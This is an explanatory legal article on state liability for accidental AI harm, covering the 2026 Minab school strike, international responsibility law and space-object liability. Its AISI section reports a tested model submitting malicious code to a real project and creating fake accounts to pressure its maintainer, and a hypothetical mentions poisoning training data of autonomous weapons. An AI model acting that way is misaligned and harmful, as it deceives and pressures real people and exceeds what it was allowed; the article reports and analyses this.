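# State Liability and Compensation for Accidental Harm Caused by AI

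## Accidental harm by a state's AI: the cases and the legal terms

State liability for accidental AI harm concerns when a government must compensate people whom its AI systems have accidentally hurt. Governments use such systems in war, to help choose targets, and in peacetime, in policing, public benefits, transport and the testing of new models. No single treaty settles who pays when one of these systems causes harm. Victims have to rely on law that states wrote for other problems, such as falling satellites or cross-border pollution, or hope for a voluntary payment. Two events in 2026 show how widely the cases differ. One killed more than 150 people in a war, while the other took place in a government test, and the institute that ran it reports no harm.

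### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the building had become a school more than a decade earlier and had its own fence, but still stood inside the same walled compound as the base. Teachers had heard that the war had begun and were calling parents to pick up their children when the missiles hit.

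Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media soon settled on 168, the figure that Amnesty International (2026) used in March. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the total to 156, of whom 120 were pupils. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, lists 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In the same record, its count of deaths corroborated by independent sources is 152. Egypt Independent reports an outlying toll of 168 children and 14 adults, which it attributes to Iranian state media.

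The Pentagon investigated but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) in Newsweek. The public knows of them through officials who talked to journalists. Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation relied on people involved in the internal review, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises its main points. Military records still labelled the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir software, then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the American strikes, trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff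 cuts.

Other reporting gives more detail on the stale record and the staffing. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which summarises a US media report of 19 September, describes commercial satellite images from 2018 that showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts had halted the office's work on the military's "no-strike lists", which name schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

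It is less clear how much the software was to blame. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack. That makes Maven a decision-support system, which recommends targets or actions for a human to approve, rather than an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed.

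Human approval may not have been much of a check, however. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review what such systems give them. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the report that 凤凰网 relayed. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, some users relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. Some targeting experts, unlike critics of AI, want more automation. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare target records with public map services and refer anomalies to a human.

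Whether the strike was an accident is also in dispute, and so is American involvement. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." The US military had by then said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Guard base. (After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.) Sources who spoke to Egypt Independent called the strike accidental and blamed it at least in part on outdated intelligence. In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. EconoTimes describes the crime as making a civilian object the object of an attack. The Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), describes it as launching indiscriminate attacks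 and says the finding also covered a second strike, in the city of Lamerd.

The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact. This rules out a stray missile but not a mistake, since planners who believed an old database entry would have aimed at that building. Whether such a mistake makes the strike unlawful depends on whether the planners took the precautions required by international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. Amnesty concluded in March that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions. The mission called for full reparations to victims, but its report is not legally binding and it has no power to bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes.

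### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. In July 2026 it gave several models a security challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the worst incident that followed involved Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. It submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code.

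The maintainer refused the code, and the October account says that "no real-world harm was caused". According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute ran the challenge 122 times on seven models, and in ten of those runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes as having "impacted real people and organizations". The two accounts can be reconciled, because the institute acknowledges limited real-world effects in contained circumstances, and a person can receive deceptive messages and lose time over them without suffering damage that a court would compensate.

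Nobody told the model to deceive anyone, but the institute's own choices made the incident possible. Its staff had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The institute concedes that it was too slow to revisit its earlier judgment about internet access as models improved, and that in several instances only human vigilance stopped the model from succeeding.

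The model's own account of its conduct does little to settle what it "meant". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-ran the scenario in simulation and found that the model's reasoning frequently described its targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This has limited bearing on liability, because a claim would be against the institute, which plainly did not intend the attack. The incident was a near miss by a government body in peacetime, so any claim would fall under ordinary domestic law or the rules on cross-border harm, not the law of war.

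### Malfunctions and standards of liability

The legal term "malfunction" means an output or action of a system that its operators did not intend. If a household robot mower crosses the boundary its owner set and shreds the neighbour's roses, that is a malfunction. The cause may be a broken sensor, but the term also covers a mower in perfect order whose manual warns that it will miss the boundary once in every 5,000 passes, because the owner knows about the error rate but does not intend the mower to destroy the roses.

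By that definition, Maven's recommendation of the school was a malfunction if the reported facts are right, because Central Command wanted military targets. This is true even if the software processed its data as designed. It would not be a malfunction if the planners knew the building was a school.

Whether the mower's owner has to pay for the roses depends on the rule in force.

**Fault liability**, or negligence, makes the owner pay only if they took less care than the law required. The neighbour has to show that the owner did something wrong, such as ignoring a recall notice or never testing the boundary. If the owner serviced the mower on schedule and walked the boundary that morning, the neighbour pays for the new roses.

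**Strict liability** makes the owner pay however careful they were. The neighbour still has to show that this mower did the damage, but the service records no longer matter. In many legal systems the owner could still escape liability by showing that the neighbour had moved the boundary marker, or that an extraordinary flood had carried the mower across the boundary.

**Absolute liability** is strict liability with almost no defences. The owner can no longer use the flood as a defence, only extreme conduct by the neighbour, such as deliberately luring the mower into the flower bed to get the roses replaced. The term appears in the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, which applies it to damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight.

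**Due diligence**, by contrast, is a duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, and a person can meet it even if harm follows. The owner who tests the boundary and installs the updates has met the duty even if the roses die. In international law the duty often concerns what other people do, so a better comparison may be a town council that has to keep residents' mowers from damaging property in the next town. If the council makes sensible rules and carries out inspections, it has met its duty even if one mower gets through.

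The choice between fault and strict liability would change both 2026 cases. Under a fault rule, a family from Minab would rely on the unread satellite evidence, the staff cuts and the excessive trust in Maven, and would badly need the report that the Pentagon has not released. Under strict liability, the only question would be whether American missiles hit the school. In the British case, a fault claim could begin with the institute's concession about internet access, which a strict liability claim would not need. Either British claim would probably fail for lack of damage.

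### Unlawful acts and lawful ones

International lawyers distinguish state responsibility from international liability. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches its international obligations, and it must then make full reparation. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, set out the general rules on responsibility in 2001. International liability is a duty to compensate for harm caused by a lawful activity. The Commission took up liability in 1978, and states have been much slower to accept this duty.

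Suppose the street has a rule against mowing on Sundays. Responsibility corresponds to the case of an owner who mows on a Sunday and ruins the roses. That owner has broken the rule, must stop, and must make good the damage. Liability corresponds to the case of an owner who ruins the roses while mowing on a Tuesday, as the rules allow. If the street also has a rule that whoever runs a mower pays for what it destroys, this owner owes the money but may mow again the following week.

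Whether responsibility requires carelessness depends on the obligation. An owner who mows on a Sunday after misreading the calendar in good faith still breaches the Sunday rule, because it makes no exception for honest error. A duty of due diligence is breached only by failing to make reasonable efforts. Much of the law that protects people from state AI systems requires only due diligence, including large parts of the law on precautions in attack. Neither testing a model nor using targeting software is unlawful in itself. A malfunction that occurs despite reasonable care may therefore breach no obligation. In that case, the victims have no claim under the law of responsibility and need a liability rule, which does not yet exist for AI at the international level.

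### Why lack of intent does not settle the matter

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge unless it or other applicable law provides otherwise, and a mistake of fact can be a defence if it shows that the accused lacked them. A targeting officer who honestly took the school for a Guard building did not intend to attack a school. Some charges may still be possible, because some war crimes judgments have accepted recklessness, and domestic offences such as manslaughter may require only gross carelessness. But a prosecutor will have little basis for charges over an ordinary accident in which people trusted a system that was usually right.

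For a duty to pay compensation, the Commission's 2001 rules contain no general requirement of intent. Whether a state of mind matters depends on the obligation. Domestic law works in much the same way. The mower's owner would not be prosecuted for criminal damage but may well have to replace the roses. Compensation is about who should bear a loss that has already happened, and denying it is a decision to leave the loss with the victim.

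Fault liability can address the reported failures at Minab if someone can prove them. Suppose instead that the records had been current, the civilian-harm office had been fully staffed, and an officer had looked carefully at the images, but the software had still mistaken a school for a barracks. Suppose also that testers had measured the software's error rate in advance. By O'Connor's account, the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 1,000, the month would have produced about 13 wrong targets. Commanders would have known to expect about that many mistakes, but not where they would happen. Should the state compensate the families harmed by those mistakes even though it was careful?

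## When a malfunction is a breach of international law

Under the law of state responsibility, a careful state will often owe the victims of a malfunction nothing, because most of the rules that protect civilians from mistaken attacks are duties to take care. The general rules of state responsibility come from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. The articles don't mention weapons or software. They govern what happens once a state has broken an obligation, which has to come from another source, such as the Geneva Conventions or the UN Charter.

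For an AI malfunction the test has five steps:

1. Attribution (Articles 4 to 11): the conduct must count as the state's own.
2. Breach (Article 2): the conduct must violate an obligation that binds that state.
3. Excuse (Articles 20 to 25): the state may plead one of six circumstances, such as force majeure, that remove the wrongfulness of the act.
4. Compensation despite an excuse (Article 27(b)): a successful plea leaves open whether the state must still pay for material loss.
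5. Reparation (Article 31): without an excuse, the state must make full reparation for the injury.

Harm is irrelevant to the first three steps. Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can be responsible for a breach that injured nobody, but damage without a breach does not make it responsible.

### Attribution

Attribution is usually the easiest step when the AI system is the state's own, although many people expect it to be difficult because no human being may have picked the particular victim. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, the police and every ministry, is the state's conduct. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so a state cannot disown a strike by arguing that its officers broke the rules of engagement.

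The other articles mostly cover people who are not ordinarily part of the state's government. Article 5 covers private bodies that exercise governmental authority under the law, such as a company that runs a prison. Article 6 covers organs on loan from another state, and Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 9 covers people who carry out government functions when the authorities have collapsed, and Article 10 covers rebels who go on to form a government. Article 11 covers conduct that a state adopts as its own. For AI, these provisions matter mainly when a contractor operates the system. In both 2026 cases, the state's own staff operated it. Palantir supplied Maven, but US Central Command chose what to attack. Anthropic built Mythos 5, but the AI Security Institute, part of a British ministry, ran the test.

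Boutin notes, however, that the articles attribute only human conduct, so nobody is responsible for an outcome to which no human act or omission contributed. An operator who formally supervises a system but cannot influence it has arguably done nothing that the law could attribute. She therefore looks for an earlier human decision that did shape the outcome. If a soldier uses object-recognition software to aid their own eyesight, the soldier's conduct is enough. If an air defence system runs in automatic mode, the operator has only moments to intervene, so the relevant conduct is that of the people who activated the system and set its limits. Decision-support systems such as Maven lie in between. The state answers for the operators' judgment if they really weigh the recommendations, but for senior officers' decision to adopt the system if speed and volume make approval a formality.

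Pacholska (2022) reaches the same result more directly in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*. International humanitarian law (IHL) places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. A commander who fields an autonomous weapon without being able to foresee that it will engage only lawful targets has already breached those duties, and the state is responsible for the breach because the commander is one of its organs. She adds that establishing responsibility doesn't require proof that the commander's act caused the deaths, although causation matters later, when the parties work out what reparation covers.

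Pacholska dislikes that this route makes the state's responsibility depend on treating a commander as a wrongdoer, even if the weapon had passed its legal review and then failed in conditions just like those of its tests. For future weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation, she suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state, so that the state answers for it directly. Boutin is wary of a similar approach under Article 8 because it implies that a machine can be a legal subject. No state has adopted either idea. Both scholars conclude that AI creates no gap in attribution, and their arguments are persuasive for systems that a state's own people deploy.

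The rule is even broader in war. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes a party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and many commentators take this to include what soldiers do off duty. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but the 1907 Hague Convention IV, to which the United States is a party, contains nearly the same sentence. Article 91 also requires a party that violates the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands", but it does not establish whether a mistaken attack is a violation.

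### Mistakes and the standard of care

Once the conduct is the state's, the outcome turns on how much care the rule in question demands. Three rules of IHL matter most in an attack:

- **Distinction** forbids making civilians or civilian objects the target.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the incidental harm that the attacker expects it to cause civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
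- **Precaution** obliges attackers, under Article 57 of Protocol I, to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.

The duty of precaution is explicitly a duty of effort, but the wording of the rule of distinction has no such limit, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaches it.

The usual test in tribunals and military manuals is whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have made the same decision. In an early example, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for, among other things, laying waste to northern Norway in 1944. The judges found that the destruction had not been militarily necessary, but they acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed that Soviet forces were close behind him.

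Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, has suggested that an "honest and reasonable" mistake of fact in armed conflict is not a violation of international law. The attackers must have sincerely believed that the target was military, and a competent person in their position could have believed it too after every feasible check. A commander who never looked at the available images would fail this test, however sincere the belief.

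The contrary argument rests on the text of Protocol I, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" but does not use that word in the basic rule of distinction. The drafters could have required a guilty state of mind in the basic rule and did not, so the rule should apply to mistakes as well. On this reading, a state that bombs a school by mistake has committed a breach even if it was careful.

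Pacholska cautiously sides with the mistaken attacker. She cites a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the very few bodies to have ruled on state responsibility for violations of IHL. The Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence of intent to target civilians or of other unlawful conduct. She also cites a 2017 English High Court judgment on arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which described distinction as a ban on *intentional* attacks, and official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States.

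The Eritrean award and the English remark are weak support for this view. The award concerned shelling, which can burn civilian property without anyone having mistaken it for a military target, and Pacholska concedes that the remark was arguably incidental to the decision. She rejects another popular argument, that states must regard honest mistakes as lawful because they pay for them only as a favour. She replies that states make the same voluntary payments after plainly unlawful attacks.

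Pacholska gives the example of an automated defence system guarding a military base. Armed fighters attack a nearby village, and the villagers flee towards the base in the dark, carrying machetes for protection. The system flags them as a threat, and they ignore lights and audio warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat, they do, and the commander orders the system to fire. Pacholska finds no breach if no other check was feasible, whether the error began with the software or the sentries. In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires with no separate confirmation. The state is then responsible because it has not done everything feasible to verify the target.

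The UN Charter, which governs whether a state may use force against another at all, raises the same dispute. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, the right exists only if there really was an attack, and a state that fires because of a false alarm breaks the Charter however careful it was. State practice gives some support to excusing such mistakes. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a hostile military aircraft, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it responsible, and Britain, France, Italy, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree. Milanovic, who has studied the question closely, would tentatively excuse only an honest and objectively reasonable mistake in a defensive reaction made with no time to deliberate. That would not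 cover an air campaign planned in advance.

### Weapons reviews

Some of a state's duties arise before it uses the system. Article 36 of Protocol I obliges a party that develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A party that skips this review is in breach even if the weapon never harms anyone.

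Article 36 sets no minimum performance standard. Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has pointed out that a test may show that a weapon recognises a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, but somebody then has to decide what is good enough. There is little public information about where states draw that line. Neil Davison, formerly an adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues for a very high level of confidence, because commanders using autonomous weapons have to judge an attack's lawfulness earlier than usual.

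Boutin argues that decision-support software can be a "means or method" of warfare even though it fires nothing, so the duty to review covers it too. She also argues that states must test the systems they buy as well as those they build. A state cannot plead wilful blindness if it never asked the supplier how its product works, and a state that keeps developing a system it knows cannot comply with the law is already in breach.

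A weapons review would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. The reported fault was an old database entry, and software that passes every test can still recommend the wrong building if its records are wrong. Article 36 does not bind the United States, which conducts weapons reviews as a matter of its own policy. Even a state bound by the article would owe compensation for failing to conduct a review only if a claimant could link that failure to the deaths.

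### Force majeure and compensation despite an excuse

A state that has broken a rule can still try to excuse itself, and the plea that best fits a malfunction is force majeure. Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had assumed the risk.

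Fatemah Albader, of Kuwait International Law School, has tested this excuse against autonomous weapons one element at a time, and she concludes that it should never succeed:

- **Unforeseen event or irresistible force.** A semi-autonomous weapon killed and wounded South African soldiers in 2007, and diplomats and parliamentary committees have since warned of malfunctions and hijacking. States can hardly call such events unforeseen. Hacking might be unavoidable in a given case, but the state could have avoided it by not deploying the weapon.
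- **Control.** A state chooses to deploy its weapons, so their malfunctions are never beyond its control.
- **Material impossibility.** Here she concedes something. A state that cannot regain control of a hijacked weapon could probably meet this element.
- **The state's own conduct.** The answer depends on the facts of each case. Burundi failed when it pleaded force majeure for expelling Libyan residents, because the expulsion had been its own decision.
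- **Assumption of risk.** In her view every remaining plea fails at this point, because a state that deploys such a weapon accepts that it may go wrong.

She adds that under Article 26 no excuse can justify breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it. She counts the basic principles of IHL among these norms.

If the arguments about control and risk were right, force majeure could never apply to any weapon, because some state chose to use each one. Yet Albader accepts an example from a 1977 UN study, in which an aircraft in distress accidentally releases its bombs. If the crew could not have avoided the distress, the state may have an excuse, although its air force chose to load the bombs. Pacholska writes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but not a design flaw that the state overlooked. Albader compares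 the risk a state assumes by using AI weapons to the risk under the space liability convention, but states accepted that risk expressly, in a treaty, while her rule for AI weapons is a proposal.

Her conclusion still holds for most AI errors, but on a narrower ground. A state that has measured its system's error rate has foreseen the errors, which defeats the plea. Neglect defeats it too. In 1906, gunners on a French warship accidentally killed an American on a passing ship during firing practice, and France paid compensation.

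Force majeure therefore matters little when the underlying rule requires only reasonable care, because a careful state has not broken the rule and a careless state cannot use the excuse. It matters mainly where the rule is strict, as on the strict reading of the Charter, or where an outsider has interfered.

If a state does win on force majeure, Article 27(b) preserves "the question of compensation for any material loss". Some scholars see this as a route to payment without fault, and the international lawyer Yaël Ronen has relied on it in this way. It is a weak basis for such payment because the article leaves the question open, and the Commission's commentary does not specify when a state would have to pay. "Material loss" is also narrower than injury and would leave out grief. Above all, the article applies only to a state that needs an excuse. An honest mistake is not among the six circumstances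 in the Commission's list, and if the mistake means that the state broke no rule, Article 27(b) does not apply.

If the state has no excuse, Article 31 requires it to make full reparation for material and moral damage. The state cannot restore the dead, so in a case like Minab reparation would mean money and what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or an apology. Article 30 also requires the state to stop any continuing breach and, where circumstances call for it, to offer guarantees that the breach will not happen again. The injured state would ordinarily bring the claim, so the claimant would be Iran, not the families.

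### Three accidents at sea

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former US State Department lawyer, has applied these rules to AI systems that can start a fight. In her scenarios, State A deploys autonomous underwater vehicles that launch missiles when their software detects an attack.

**The flawed system.** State A has put the vehicles through its standard tests. Two warships of State B then cross State A's territorial sea peacefully, as international law allows. The software classifies them as an imminent threat, and the vehicles sink them. On the strict reading of the Charter, State A has committed a breach. Under a reasonableness test, it may not have, provided its training and testing were sound, and Deeks would require State A to prove that they were. State B has little recourse under IHL because warships are lawful targets in war, and the only remaining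 issue is whether State A reviewed the weapon properly.

In one hypothetical, State B secretly corrupts the data on which State A trains its vehicles. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship from neighbouring State C, carrying 1,000 passengers, for a naval vessel about to attack, and they fire on the ship and on a naval operations centre in State C. If State B corrupted the data before State A's weapons review, State A is probably responsible, since a reasonable state would have protected its data and its tests should have caught the problem. If State B broke in after the testing, State A can argue that it met the standard of care, or plead force majeure. Some lawyers would accept that plea, while others would reply that anyone who fields autonomous weapons should expect hackers. State B's sabotage would be an unlawful interference in State A's affairs, and if State B could foresee the launch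 of missiles, the argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against State C grows much stronger.

In one scenario, State A's autonomous vehicles approach State B's and probe them with active sonar. State B's vehicles respond with acoustic jamming, as designed. State A's vehicles treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and State B's vehicles respond with missiles that sink State A's. Nobody dies and the targets are military, so neither state has violated international humanitarian law. Both could plead force majeure in response to a claim under the UN Charter. Deeks thinks the better view is that both acted unreasonably. Such an encounter might have counted as force majeure in 2015, but autonomous vehicles are now common enough that their owners should foresee it.

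Deeks tentatively concludes that states must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way under both bodies of law. For AI systems that can start hostilities, she also wants very high confidence levels, friendly hackers who try to break in, and trials against a rival AI system before deployment. If states do not regard these checks as part of reasonableness, she proposes a higher standard, which she calls "abundance of caution". State A would probably fail that standard in the first scenario, and both states would almost certainly fail it in the third.

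The proposal would increase states' liability for carelessness, but it would still require fault. Deeks reasons that robust testing should have prevented the flawed system's error. If a tribunal inferred from every serious error that the testing had been too weak, "abundance of caution" would work much like strict liability. Without that inference, a state that ran all the extra checks and still sank the wrong ships would owe nothing.

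### The Minab strike under each version of the facts

Attribution is not a serious obstacle to a claim over the Minab strike. It would defeat a claim only if President Trump's denial were true, and the physical evidence is against it. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the weapon was a Tomahawk, a missile that only the United States fires in that war. In May, Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, accepted that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

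The UN fact-finding mission identified the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" in a paragraph quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) explains that the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case, and the Opinio Juris post is harsher, calling the analysis "unconvincing" in its title. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information, and the Associated Press reported that the State Department did not consider the findings credible.

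The classification is awkward because an indiscriminate attack under Protocol I is typically one that the attacker does not, or cannot, direct at a specific military objective, and the mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact. A strike by a precise missile on the building its operators chose looks more like a failure of precaution, or a breach of distinction, than an indiscriminate one. The classification makes little difference to compensation, because a state owes reparation for an ordinary violation of IHL whether or not any individual committed a crime.

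Iran's Foreign Ministry alleges the "deliberate and wanton destruction" of the school. A deliberate strike would be a clear breach of the principle of distinction, and the responsible state would owe full reparation, but the public evidence does not establish that the strike was deliberate.

If the reported facts are right, the strike was a careless mistake and the United States very probably breached the duty of precaution. The neighbouring naval base was a military objective but the converted school was not, as Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* sets out. Senator John Kennedy called the strike a mistake, but according to an analysis in Lawfare, an American site on national security law, that does not help if the military had failed to keep its no-strike lists current. In a close precedent, American aircraft mistakenly attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Pacholska,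 citing Central Command's own investigation, gives this as an example of an unintended attack that lawyers commonly regard as a violation of both precaution and distinction.

Commentators also argue about whether a person or a machine made the error. An internal American inquiry reportedly blamed human error and cleared the technology. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions whether anyone can separate the two, since targeting software shapes how people handle intelligence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but did turn it into strikes faster, leaving less room to verify it. Both points matter for preventing another such strike, but much less for responsibility, because the attackers have a duty to verify wherever the error started.

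A defence of honest and reasonable mistake would depend on whose knowledge counts. The planners apparently did not know that the building was a school, although other American analysts had recorded the change in 2019. If the test covers only the information the commander personally had, the defence might succeed. Britain's formal statement on ratifying Protocol I refers instead to information "from all sources which is reasonably available" at the time. Under that test, a record the same military had held for seven years should count, particularly for a fixed building on a target list for the first day of a war. The defence looks weak, but nobody outside the Pentagon can conclusively rule it out. In July the military had still not ordered the standard intelligence review of the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

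Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, notes that Iran may have breached its own duty to protect civilians by leaving a school beside a likely target. Such a breach would not release the United States from its obligations, but it might reduce the compensation it owes, because Article 39 of the 2001 articles allows a reduction when the injured state's negligence contributed to the injury.

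In March the UN mission said that the American and Israeli attacks on Iran were contrary to the UN Charter, Reuters reported (Le Poidevin, 2026). If a competent court or the Security Council agreed, then whatever the planners knew, the United States could also owe reparation for the damage the war caused, including damage from strikes that complied with IHL. The Security Council held Iraq liable in 1991 for any direct loss from its invasion of Kuwait, but a similar resolution against the United States is not realistic because the United States has a veto.

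### Where a careful state owes nothing

In the earlier hypothetical campaign, careful attackers still hit about 13 wrong targets in a month, as their software's measured error rate predicted. If the war itself was lawful, and honest and reasonable mistakes are not breaches, none of those strikes gives rise to a claim. Article 91 requires a violation, and there is none. Article 27(b) helps claimants only where the state needed an excuse, which it did not here. The result is the same if the error is classed as technical instead of human, because lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from a technical error as a breach of IHL either. Pacholska is uneasy about extending that approach to every AI malfunction.

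The rule on proportionality does not cover these deaths, because it compares the civilian harm an attacker expects from a particular attack with the military advantage of that attack. In each of the 13 strikes the officers expected to hit soldiers, so they did not weigh civilian deaths when deciding on any single strike, even though headquarters could have estimated in advance how many civilians would die.

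Pacholska is right that this gap is older than AI. A family whose house a tired analyst mistook for a command post has the same problem. But an army can know its software's error rate more precisely than it knows its analysts', and a commander who approves a campaign based on that rate has accepted a number of deaths that look wrongful but are not legally wrongful. Unless a court adopts the objective reading of distinction, the affected families have no right to payment under the law of state responsibility.

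## Strict liability for space objects

International law does make states pay for one kind of accident, damage on the ground from a falling spacecraft, however careful they were. This rule, known as absolute liability, comes from the Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (the Liability Convention), which opened for signature in March 1972. *International Space Law* (2025), a collection from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, includes all 28 articles. Pedrazzi's encyclopedia entry *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (2008) calls absolute liability "quite unique in international law". In more than fifty years, only one state has made a claim under the convention.

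### The Cosmos 954 claim

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and broke up over northern Canada. Radioactive fragments landed in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, across an area that the Health Canada page *COSMOS 954* puts at 124,000 square kilometres. Canada set out its case in a statement of claim, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were lethal.

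Canada first had to identify the launching state. Article I defines this as any state that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility used for the launch. More than one state can qualify. If one country's rocket lifts another country's satellite from a third country's soil, the victim's government can demand full compensation from any of the three, and the one that pays can ask the others for their share. Identifying the launching state of Cosmos 954 was easy because Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs. One fragment also had Cyrillic lettering.

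Damage was harder to show, because Article I limits damage to death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or harm to property, and the debris had injured nobody and wrecked nothing. Canada argued that radioactive fragments had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property.

Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable to pay compensation" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, whether or not it was at fault. Canada therefore only had to show that the satellite was Soviet and had caused the damage. The Soviet government said the reactor was designed to be destroyed completely during re-entry. Under a fault rule, that might have been the start of a defence, and Canada would have needed Soviet engineering records to answer it.

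Under Article VI, a launching state avoids liability only to the extent that it can prove gross negligence, or a deliberate act or omission, by the claimant state or people that state represents. It loses this defence if the activity that caused the damage broke international law, including the UN Charter. Sabotage by an outsider is no defence. In Ashley Deeks's scenario of the sabotaged underwater vehicles, a rule like Article VI would make State A pay for the harm to the cruise ship, however careful it had been, and leave it to pursue the saboteur itself.

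Article VII of the convention excludes harm to the launching state's own nationals, even when they are abroad. It also excludes harm to foreigners who are helping to operate the object or who are near a launch or recovery site by invitation.

Only a government can make a claim. The victim's own government normally does this, but if it does not, the state where the damage happened may. The claim goes through diplomats or, if the two countries have no diplomatic relations, through another state or the UN Secretary-General. The claimant does not have to try the launching state's courts first. Under Article X, the claim must be made within one year of the damage or of the date on which the claimant identified the launching state, and the year starts earlier if the claimant should have found out sooner. Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the deadline.

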